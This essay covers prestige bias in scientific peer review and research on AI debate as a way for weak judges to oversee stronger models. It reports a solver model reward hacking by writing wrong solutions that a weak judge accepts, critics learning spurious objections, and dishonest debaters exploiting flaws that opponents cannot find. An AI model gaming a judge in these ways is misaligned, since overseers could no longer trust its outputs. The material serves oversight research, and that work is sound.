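The largest effect comes from an experiment with a single finance paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had a journal editor send 3,299 invitations to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The paper had never been online, so nobody could look up who wrote it.

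The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, because an author's name could not have influenced their decision to take part. Their recommendations were as follows.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Accept, or accept after minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 59% |

Seeing Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions. Although Smith really was an author, and a reviewer might reasonably expect a better paper from him, his name had no bearing on how well the data supported the conclusions, which reviewers could judge from the manuscript in front of them.

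The evidence that obscurity hurts an author is weaker than the evidence that fame helps one. In another part of the experiment, the invitation to review named the author. Reviewers who agreed to read the paper knowing it was Inoua's were milder, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous version, while Smith's advantage remained large. The experiment used only one paper and one exceptionally famous man, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an ordinary professor.

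*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Four reviewers read each paper submitted, and only two of them could see who had written it. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for authors from top universities and 2.10 for authors from top companies. A paper with an even chance of a favourable review without names would have a 62 per cent chance if the reviewer saw a famous author's name.

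Reviewers were not assigned to papers fully at random, because they first bid for the papers they wanted. Those who could see authors' names bid for fewer papers and preferred papers from top institutions. Some of them may have chosen a paper because they already liked the author's work, which would make the effect of the name look bigger than it was.

Older experiments give a mixed picture. Tomkins and colleagues describe the best-known one, in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the journals that had already published them, under invented names and obscure affiliations. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. When a machine learning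 conference later had two committees review some of the same submissions separately, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers the first had accepted. Some of the eight papers would therefore probably have been rejected even under their original names.

The economist Rebecca Blank ran a larger and fairer test at the *American Economic Review*, where she randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who either could or could not see the authors' names. Authors at institutions in the middle of the ranking did better when reviewers knew who they were, but authors at the very top institutions did not. Perhaps reviewers would have liked the top economists' papers anyway, or guessed who wrote them when the names were hidden.

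### Does a famous name tell reviewers anything useful?

Reviewers who favour a famous author are not necessarily making a mistake. If famous authors write better papers, and a quick reader can't see all of a paper's qualities, the author's name may help reviewers judge its quality. To find out whether it does, researchers need to know what happened to the papers afterwards.

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, had reviewers judge 530 conference submissions both with and without the authors' names. Visible names helped submissions with senior co-authors, but did not make reviews noticeably better at predicting which work journals would eventually publish. Neither kind of review predicted which of the accepted talks would be good. An earlier version of the paper concluded that reviewers' preferences did not rest on well-calibrated beliefs about authors.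 The two methods agreed on only 40 per cent of the top submissions, and with that much noise the study could easily have missed a little useful information in the names.

ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, comes close to providing a fair sample because it publishes its rejected papers as well as the accepted ones. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were so close to the acceptance threshold that an official called an area chair had to decide. Among papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. A stricter statistical test could not rule out chance as the explanation, but the gap was 2.8 points and passed that test in the 2026 submissions, which Ibrahim and colleagues had set aside to check the result.

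ICLR hides authors' names, but authors may post their papers publicly before the decision. The gap was 3.4 points among papers already public under their authors' names and 0.2 among the rest. This suggests that names influenced area chairs who had seen them, although authors who post early may differ in other ways.

Ibrahim and colleagues then traced about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. Those from lesser institutions collected fewer citations than those with the same scores from top institutions. If area chairs had been demanding more from authors at lesser institutions, the papers they rejected should have included some unusually good ones, which would have done well elsewhere. The citation counts are therefore some evidence that the chairs weren't throwing away good work, but the evidence is weak, because scientists also cite papers partly for the name on them. Chairs who used an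 accurate estimate of each institution's quality would produce the same pattern, while still breaking the conference's rule that names should not count.

The gap of one to three points at ICLR is much smaller than the 43 points between Smith and Inoua, but the settings were very different. At ICLR, reviewers' scores had already narrowed the choice, most names were hidden, and probably few authors were as famous as a Nobel laureate. Other studies of hiding names in practice also found modest effects. *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021), which covers 5,027 papers, found that prestige bias fell somewhat when ICLR first hid names in 2018, but that acceptances hardly changed because many of the affected papers were good enough to get in anyway. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) cites a policy that encouraged authors to remove their names, without requiring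 it, and raised acceptance for low-prestige authors by 5.6 per cent.

Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, analysed 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. *Science* accepted 11.6 per cent of papers from the most prestigious fifth of institutions and 3.4 per cent from the bottom two fifths. Editors there first decide which papers to send for review, and outside experts then read those in detail. After adjusting for topic, team size and other differences, Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage of the most prestigious institutions was about a third as large in the expert review as in the editors' first decision.

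Close reading may weaken the influence of a name, as easier testimony did for the mock jurors who heard about PCBs. Another possible explanation is that the authors who reached the second stage were more alike, because the editors had already removed most of the papers they thought weak. The acceptance rates also don't separate bias from quality, since rich institutions can afford better equipment and larger teams. Even small preferences can add up to large differences between groups when they recur, as *The present and future of peer review* explains.

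*Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a similar bias in AI models that act as reviewers. All these studies, however, varied or compared the standing of a paper's authors, whereas Eddington and Pauling criticized other people's work. A closer test would give readers a sound paper and the same objection to it, tell some that a laureate wrote the objection and others that an unknown scientist did, and count how many in each group gave up the paper's conclusion.

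### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Tests of the literal claim have found little sign that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than beginners do. But an eminent scientist could also affect a field by discouraging people from entering it, as Cahn thought Pauling had done with American crystallographers.

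In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected their subfields. The scientists had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using software that groups articles by their words and keywords, the economists identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared each with similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive, to separate the effect of a death from the ordinary rise and decline of a topic.

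After a death, the number of papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison fields, while the number by everybody else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years this rise had offset the fall. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and their papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 38 per cent among the most-cited 1 per cent of all biomedical articles, but did not rise among the least-cited quarter.

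Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the stars had used formal power to keep people out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel of the US National Institutes of Health, the main funder of this research, and only three had edited a journal. The newcomers mostly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, which suggests that outsiders had preferred not to compete with someone so dominant. The dead scientist's friends may have had more formal power. Outsiders' work did not measurably grow in fields where more of these friends sat on funding panels, but this evidence is only suggestive, because such fields could differ in other ways too.

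The study makes it plausible that a scientist's great reputation can keep people out of a subject even when nobody blocks them. It does not show that the newcomers were right and the star was wrong. Their papers drew on newer ideas and often did not cite the star, but they didn't generally overturn what the field believed. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so their extra work in this field probably came at the expense of others. And a leader who keeps a young field working on shared questions may help it.

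The results apply poorly to Pauling. The effect was small and uncertain for scientists who died old, and he died at 93. The pattern around quasicrystals also differed, because the outsiders, mostly physicists, came in while he was still alive and arguing. Eddington died at 61, but astrophysics was a small field in 1944, the world was at war, and nobody has measured how his death affected the field.

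### The case for deferring to the expert

It is still reasonable to believe experts, whose opinions are usually better than an outsider's own impression. In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, had travelled from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light. Most physicists expected a mistake, though few could say where it was, and a few months later the team found a badly connected cable. Anyone who had trusted the majority would have been right. The officials who delayed Shechtman's paper for fear of another polywater reasoned the same way.

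The invented expert from the start of this section gets 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong, accepting 90 false ones and rejecting 10 true ones. A lay judge who reads the arguments carefully might be right seven times in ten, which would be a good score for an outsider to a technical field. That judge would accept 270 false claims and reject 30 true ones, for a total of 300 mistakes. By not deferring to the expert, the judge would make three times as many mistakes and miss more real discoveries.

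The peer review experiments don't contradict this, because their reviewers were specialists who could read the paper themselves. A famous name adds little for such readers and may distract them from the contents, but it can greatly help someone who would otherwise be guessing.

### When a check should outweigh an expert

Deference becomes a mistake when the judge has better evidence available, and simple arithmetic shows how much better it must be. A judge who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false puts the odds at 1 to 1. If an expert who is nine times as likely to oppose a false claim as a true one then opposes it, the odds fall to 1 to 9, a 10 per cent chance that the claim is true.

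Suppose that someone independent then checks the decisive step in the argument and finds that it holds. If that result is twenty times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it counts 20 to 1 in favour. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{20}{1}=\frac{20}{9}$$

Odds of 20 to 9 are a probability of 20/29, or about 69 per cent. The judge should now lean towards the claim, though there is still a fair chance that the expert is right.

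The answer depends heavily on how reliable the check is. The lay judge who is right seven times in ten has a check that gives odds of only 7 to 3. With that check, the odds for the claim are 7 to 27, or about 21 per cent, so this judge should still side with the expert. Starting from even odds, a judge's own check should outweigh this expert only if it is right more than nine times in ten. But if only one in ten claims of this sort is true, the odds start at 1 to 9, and even the good check raises them only to 20 to 81, or about 20 per cent. The judge would then need a second independent check to make the claim more likely than not.

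The multiplication also assumes that errors in the expert's opinion and errors in the check are independent. But an expert often opposes a claim because of the very step that somebody later checks. Eddington complained that the disputed pressure formula mixed two incompatible theories, and Møller and Chandrasekhar answered him by deriving it from Dirac's equation. His opposition then deserved less weight, to the extent that it had rested on this complaint.

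Now suppose ten of the expert's colleagues announce that they oppose the claim too. If they would have agreed with the expert whatever the truth, as McCrea was content to do with Eddington, their agreement is just as likely for a true claim as for a false one. It is therefore not evidence either way, and the odds stay at 20 to 9. A judge who mistakes the colleagues for ten independent experts multiplies the odds by 1/9 ten more times, which makes them about 1.6 billion to 1 against the claim.

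Real colleagues usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose each has an even chance of checking the claim as well as the expert did, and otherwise follows the expert. Once the expert has opposed the claim, such a colleague will oppose it 95 per cent of the time if it is false and 55 per cent of the time if it is true. The colleague's agreement then favours the claim being false by only about 1.7 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 if the colleague always checked. Reviewers may also agree because they are all reacting to the same author's name. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed more about the same paper when they couldn't see who had written it, so some of their agreement when they could see the name may have come from the name.

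Disagreement with the expert keeps its full weight as evidence, because someone who is merely following the expert never disagrees. In the same example, a colleague who supports the claim must have checked it, so that support still counts 9 to 1. Møller and Peierls were plainly not following Eddington when they supported Chandrasekhar in print. But Møller wrote his reply with Chandrasekhar, so a careful judge would not have counted it as an entirely independent check.

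## Experiments on what sways human and AI judges of debates

Credibility cues are easier to study with AI models than with scientists. An experimenter can show a model the same question twice, with no memory carried over from the first time, and change only a name, a title or a reference. The results matter in practice because companies already use AI models to grade other models' answers during training.

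### References, labels and affiliations

The first experiments, in 2024, gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, reported that AI judges took references as a sign of quality whether or not they were relevant. *Justice or Prejudice?* tested the same weakness with invented book references. But when *Style Outweighs Substance* added references to answers, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called them unnecessary and lowered the score. Wan, Wallace and Klein, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models web pages that disagreed. The models mostly preferred pages relevant to the question, and largely ignored scientific references and a neutral tone, which people find convincing.

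Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, ran a much larger test on seven models. They presented true and false claims from law, medicine, science and general knowledge, each with a real reference, an invented one or none. An invented reference attached to a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

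Khurana and colleagues see this as authority overriding what the models know. That is a strange description, because the reference supported a true claim, so a model that deferred to it would have been right. Perhaps the models noticed something wrong with the reference and rejected the claim along with it. False claims are a better test of deference. On those, invented references made three models more accurate and three less accurate, and hardly affected the seventh.

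Labels on the answers themselves have a clearer effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o chose between two answers, one labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source. Swapping the labels changed how often it chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. When the label was "human" instead of "expert", the change was 7 points. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the labels, so reading them would usually not reveal the labels' influence.

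Authorship also sways AI reviewers of scientific papers. In *Prestige over merit*, revealing who wrote an otherwise identical manuscript lowered the rate at which AI reviewers recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the initial rate of about 7 per cent. Authors from low-prestige institutions received lower quality scores in every field. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites other simulations in which AI reviewers favoured senior and prominent authors.

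### The same objection from an expert

Eddington and Pauling criticised other people's results, so the most relevant experiments vary who makes an objection. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, did this with 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model had answered, they told it that another AI assistant disagreed, but gave no reason. The assistant was anonymous in one version and a specialist in the subject in another.

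GPT-4o-mini gave up 10.0 per cent of its correct answers when the anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9 per cent when the specialist did. The specialist label made four of the five models change more answers. The fifth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed fewer and became 2.4 points more accurate. Tang and Lin suggest that the mention of a specialist may have prompted it to reread the excerpt.

Changing an answer is only a mistake if the first answer was right. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $b$ the rate at which a judge changes wrong answers, and $h$ the rate at which it changes right ones. Then

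$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so to avoid losing accuracy overall it must change wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it changes right ones. All five models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough, and the specialist's disagreement lowered their accuracy by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. For some models, the disagreement alone caused the loss and the label had no further effect.

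The cleanest comparison attributed the same two-sentence argument to either an anonymous source or an expert. Three models changed between 4 and 6 per cent more of their answers when the argument was attributed to the expert. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.3. The expert label may have less effect on newer models, although the two runs used different numbers of questions.

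The expert's argument affected models' answers much more than the expert's title did. When the expert gave a reason rather than only an answer, the share of answers that models changed rose by between 13 and 36 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B changed 43 per cent of its answers and lost 28 points of accuracy. Other differences in the wording of the prompts could explain part of this effect.

An AI assistant that specialises in a subject also has much less authority than Eddington had as Plumian Professor. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) compared endorsers at four levels of expertise and found that higher-ranked endorsers influenced the models more. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the same opinion influenced models more when it came from human experts than from friends or other AI models. Larger unanimous groups also had more influence. On average, the opinions were no guide to the right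 answer. Real experts' opinions usually are some guide, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to give them extra weight, but it is wrong to let them outweigh a text that settles the question.

Models that reason at length before answering can have the same problem. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attached unearned authority to wrong answers and found that this misled the models more on factual questions than on questions of preference. The models deferred when they were unsure of the facts, much as the mock jurors who heard about PCBs relied on the witness's credentials when the testimony was hard to follow.

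### Plausible explanations and rhetorical style

An argument can sway a judge without a famous name behind it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that handle both images and text. Adding an ordinary, plausible explanation to a wrong answer made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it. Explanations written to persuade did not lower rejection any further. When the judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led them to accept it 36 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an explanation with no real content.

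McCrea described something similar when he said he had found Eddington's arguments superficially satisfying. Eddington gave a technical reason as well as jokes, and a listener who could not test the reason might still have been reassured that there was one. An experiment that varies only the speaker's rank would not detect this effect.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how rhetorical style affects human judges. Each of 369 participants read one debate between two AI systems about who had committed a crime in a detective story. The debaters had the whole story, but the participants knew only what the debaters told them. In most of the debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgement: an early framing of the case, faulty logic, jargon or extra length. This side was sometimes right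 and sometimes wrong.

On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The average probably exaggerates the effect of such rhetoric in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge.

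They also found that participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this large gap. There were only four mysteries, each with a fixed order, so the ones in which the correct side spoke second may simply have been harder. An earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues with an AI judge found an advantage for speaking second, as Eddington did in London.

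Participants who focused on physical evidence in their explanations were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This doesn't prove that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, since better judges may look for it anyway. Only 30 per cent of participants could identify which side had used the style, but they were less likely to choose that side, so noticing a rhetorical trick may offer some protection against it.

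### Accuracy with and without debate

Most early debate experiments relied on a text that the judge could not see. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael explains the usual design. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, then argue for different answers to a question about it. They can show the judge certified quotations from the story. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. For comparison, other judges hear a single adviser, who argues for the right answer only half the time.

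In 2023 Michael and his colleagues reported that human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people, and 74 per cent of the time after hearing from a single adviser. The next year Khan and colleagues had AI models debate. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent when they heard no arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Some of these large gains came from showing judges passages from a text they did not have.

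Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding questions on mathematics, coding and logic, where the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Two later projects used claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The debaters had scientific sources, and the judges could question the debaters but had to rely on what they cited. Carro and colleagues chose ten lesser-known developments in science and technology. About half of their judges started with a mistaken general belief. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges, but they knew more about the subjects than the human judges did. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after.

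| Study | Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | Not tested |

Debate helped the human judges in both projects, but the second gain is less impressive than it looks because those judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, their final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more weight, raised the accuracy of small groups from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

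The Covid-19 experiment also shows what can happen when nobody answers a mistaken critic. In 140 sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one, and in only 49 per cent of those sessions did the judge keep the right answer. When judges who had started out right heard both sides, only 12 to 20 per cent switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been. If Chandrasekhar remembered the 1935 Paris congress correctly, the astronomers there heard Eddington speak for an hour and heard no reply. A reply might have helped some of them, though they had to judge a much harder question.

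Sceptics about Covid-19 and people with mainstream views each gained about 7 points from debate. This is encouraging, because it suggests that debate also works on people who don't already accept what scientists say. But the sceptics were not specialists, and the specialists agreed with the answers that counted as correct.

The AI judges did less well on the technology questions, perhaps because most of the judges could already answer them correctly. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be due to chance. In the Covid-19 experiment, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after a debate, about the same as people. Its accuracy was 78.5 per cent when it took on a human participant's background and beliefs and the debaters had that information.

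Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in groups. When the group was three copies of one model, the judge in the minority was much more likely to switch than the judges in the majority. A correct judge in the minority switched 26 per cent of the time, and a mistaken one 18 per cent, even though the correct judges had been slightly more confident. In groups of different models, mistaken judges in the minority switched more often than correct ones. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence, like the agreement of astronomers who were all following Eddington.

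Elasky and colleagues studied AI judges that could see the whole problem and a proposed answer. Debate helped in three pairs of models, reducing the share of wrong answers the judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge reaches a minimum level of ability.

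How often a critic persuades a judge to reject a right answer matters more for the disputes of 1935 and 1985. In the successful pairs, this error rate stayed about the same. The critic could agree with the proposed answer, though, and a good critic presumably would when the answer was right. Eddington was an excellent astrophysicist, but he had come to the wrong conclusion and would not change it.

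### Training debaters to win

The original proposal for AI debate was a training method in which models would learn from winning and losing. Training models to win should make them more truthful if lies are harder to defend than the truth, but it could make them less truthful if judges have weaknesses that a debater can exploit.

A first attempt in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first success, using debates about stories that the judge could not read.

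Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematics problems instead. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during the experiment, judged whether each solution was right, and each role received more reward when the judge agreed with it. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the criticism, but no answer key.

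Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and then stayed near the peak. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and training without the critic.

In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Capping criticisms at 150 words solved this but left less room for legitimate explanation. In another 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critics learned to make spurious objections. They condemned even correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language, and a weak judge increasingly believed them. The solver's answers still improved, but the judge's verdicts became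 less reliable.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training that needed fewer resources. They generated many solutions and criticisms for each of 28 problems and selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the criticisms most likely to win added little. With so few problems, they could easily have missed a small effect. On one set of formal proof problems, letting the solver reply lowered accuracy.

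Training to win can therefore raise accuracy, but the result depends on the judge and on what the critic is allowed to do. These experiments also give more evidence about tricks than about honest error. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied questions without agreed answers, and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If that holds for factual questions, it favours the truth only when the models' beliefs are true. Eddington and Pauling were probably more persuasive because they believed what they said.

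### How closely these tests resemble 1935 and 1985

The experiments with hidden stories are a little like the quasicrystal dispute, because both sides accept a certified quotation as genuine, just as both sides accepted Shechtman's photograph. But a quotation can often settle a question about a story, whereas the photograph needed specialist interpretation, and the decisive X-ray evidence came later. The white dwarf dispute had even less in common with these tests, because nobody could quote a passage that settled the pressure of matter at two tonnes per cubic centimetre.

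The debaters in most of these experiments were also copies of one model, so neither outranked the other. The experiments on expert labels varied rank, but mostly outside a debate. The judges usually had to choose one of two answers within minutes, whereas an astronomer in 1935 could reasonably have said "I don't know yet" and waited for better evidence.

The biggest difference between these experiments and the two historical disputes is the choice of questions. Experimenters need to know the right answer to score the judges, so they usually pick questions whose answers specialists already accept. Those answers can surprise the public, but a judge who always sided with the specialists would get all of them right. In both historical disputes, a judge who sided with the most famous specialist would have been wrong.

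The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to the Eddington and Pauling cases. One of its ten topics was whether astronomers have captured an image of a black hole. The false side could argue that an object from which no light escapes would look completely black, which is simple and sounds convincing. The true claim needs a longer explanation. But astronomers do not find the true claim absurd, and no eminent astronomer appears on the false side.

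No published study seems to have tested judges directly on a true claim that experts find absurd. The Eddington and Pauling disputes would make poor tests for AI judges because the models' training data includes the outcomes. A model might side with Shechtman today because its training data mentions his Nobel Prize, rather than because of the arguments in the debate.

### An experiment that would test the case directly

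Mathematics would be a good place to start, because computers can check proofs. The experimenters would collect statements with a checked proof or counterexample that was not yet public. Before revealing the answers, they would ask specialists which statements they expected to be true. They would then keep a mix of true and false statements that most specialists had rejected. Without the false ones, a judge could get a perfect score by always siding against the specialists.

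Two copies of one AI model would then debate each statement before a judge who could not solve the problem alone. The judges could be people with some mathematical training or weaker AI models. The side against the statement would make the same objections to every judge, but only some judges would learn that an eminent mathematician shared its view. The other side would get to reply to the objections in some debates but not in others. These two variations would give four versions of each debate.

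If judges are right about half the time, the experimenters would need nearly 400 judges in each version, or about 1,600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference. They would also need many statements, because with only a few they could mistake the difficulty of one problem for an effect of rank, as could have happened with the four detective stories.

A fair scoring method would not penalise judges merely for giving weight to an expert. The experimenters could tell them how reliable the expert was, ask how likely they thought the statement was to be true, and ask again after showing them that an independent check had confirmed the disputed step. If a judge starts from even odds, expert opposition that counts 9 to 1 against the statement should lower the estimate to 10 per cent, and a check that counts 20 to 1 in its favour should then raise it to about 69 per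 cent. If judges who knew of the expert's opposition stayed near 10 per cent after seeing the check, they would still be deferring when they had good reason to stop.

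## How debate rules would have handled the two disputes

Theorists of AI debate look for rules under which a weak judge reaches the right answer when both sides argue as well as they can. Some of those rules, and some older habits of scholarly argument, would have changed what astronomers heard in 1935 and what crystallographers read after 1985.

### How a debate shrinks a large question

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one AI system, Alice, says how many primes there are below a trillion, and another, Bob, says she is wrong. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count that far. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same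 way, and repeat. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

The full case for an answer is a huge branching tree of arguments and replies, but a debate follows only one path through it. The path is informative because each debater attacks where the other is weakest. This works only if a debater who switches to a different argument loses, and if refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however many others there are. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check simple steps could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. The class of problems that a judge can settle by only checking finished solutions is almost certainly much smaller.

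The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the product is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that no range contains one. Bob knows that this is false for at least one range but can't tell which, and Alice may not know either. If he picks the wrong range, she wins. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

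In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller parts until the judge can check one directly. Alice earns points according to how far off Bob was.

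Suppose that one of Alice's ten parts is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true, though he is certain that they aren't all true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she splits that part into ten smaller ones in the next round, and any flaw is just as hard to find, his error falls to about 1 point.

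Unfortunately, Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. If her claim needs all ten parts and all ten are true, he can still give each one 90 per cent and call the whole claim false, and she can again point only to small errors. The method therefore works only for arguments that survive small errors in their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

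$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low ρ means a sturdy argument. If two thirds of studies favour a drug, a critic must overturn a quarter of the favourable ones to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10.

If an honest Alice can't find a stable way to divide her claim, she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it keeps false claims from winning. Their proof also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every question the debate might reach, and it guarantees good results only on average over many questions. Each extra part multiplies Bob's work by about eight, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem that was caused by the earlier definition of stability.

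*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same kind of argument, with simpler rules. Alice divides her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob can either pick a part to dispute or show that her conclusion depends too delicately on the parts, in which case she loses at once. He doesn't need to know where the mistake is. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies favour the drug when there is really no majority, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable don't belong there. Bob will find one of them at least a quarter of the time with one random pick, and more than 99 per cent of the time with seventeen. If she relies on only 50 studies out of 99, Bob can object that a single bad one would reverse the majority.

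Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better if they use only the judge's verdicts on small questions, without examining how the judge reaches them. All these theorems assume the judge gets the last small question right.

### White dwarfs: a reconstruction

Eddington and Chandrasekhar never debated under such rules. This reconstruction uses arguments that they published or could have made in 1935.

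Chandrasekhar claims that no white dwarf made of helium or carbon can exceed 1.43 solar masses. He divides the claim into three parts: the 4/3 rule for the pressure of fast electrons, the balance between pressure and gravity in every layer, and the numerical solution. Under debate rules, Eddington must name the first part he thinks is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest this requirement for checking very long proofs, because a critic who names the first mistake has accepted everything before it and can't go on rejecting one step after another. Eddington names the pressure rule, so the judge only has to decide whether that rule for electrons is right and doesn't need to consider stars.

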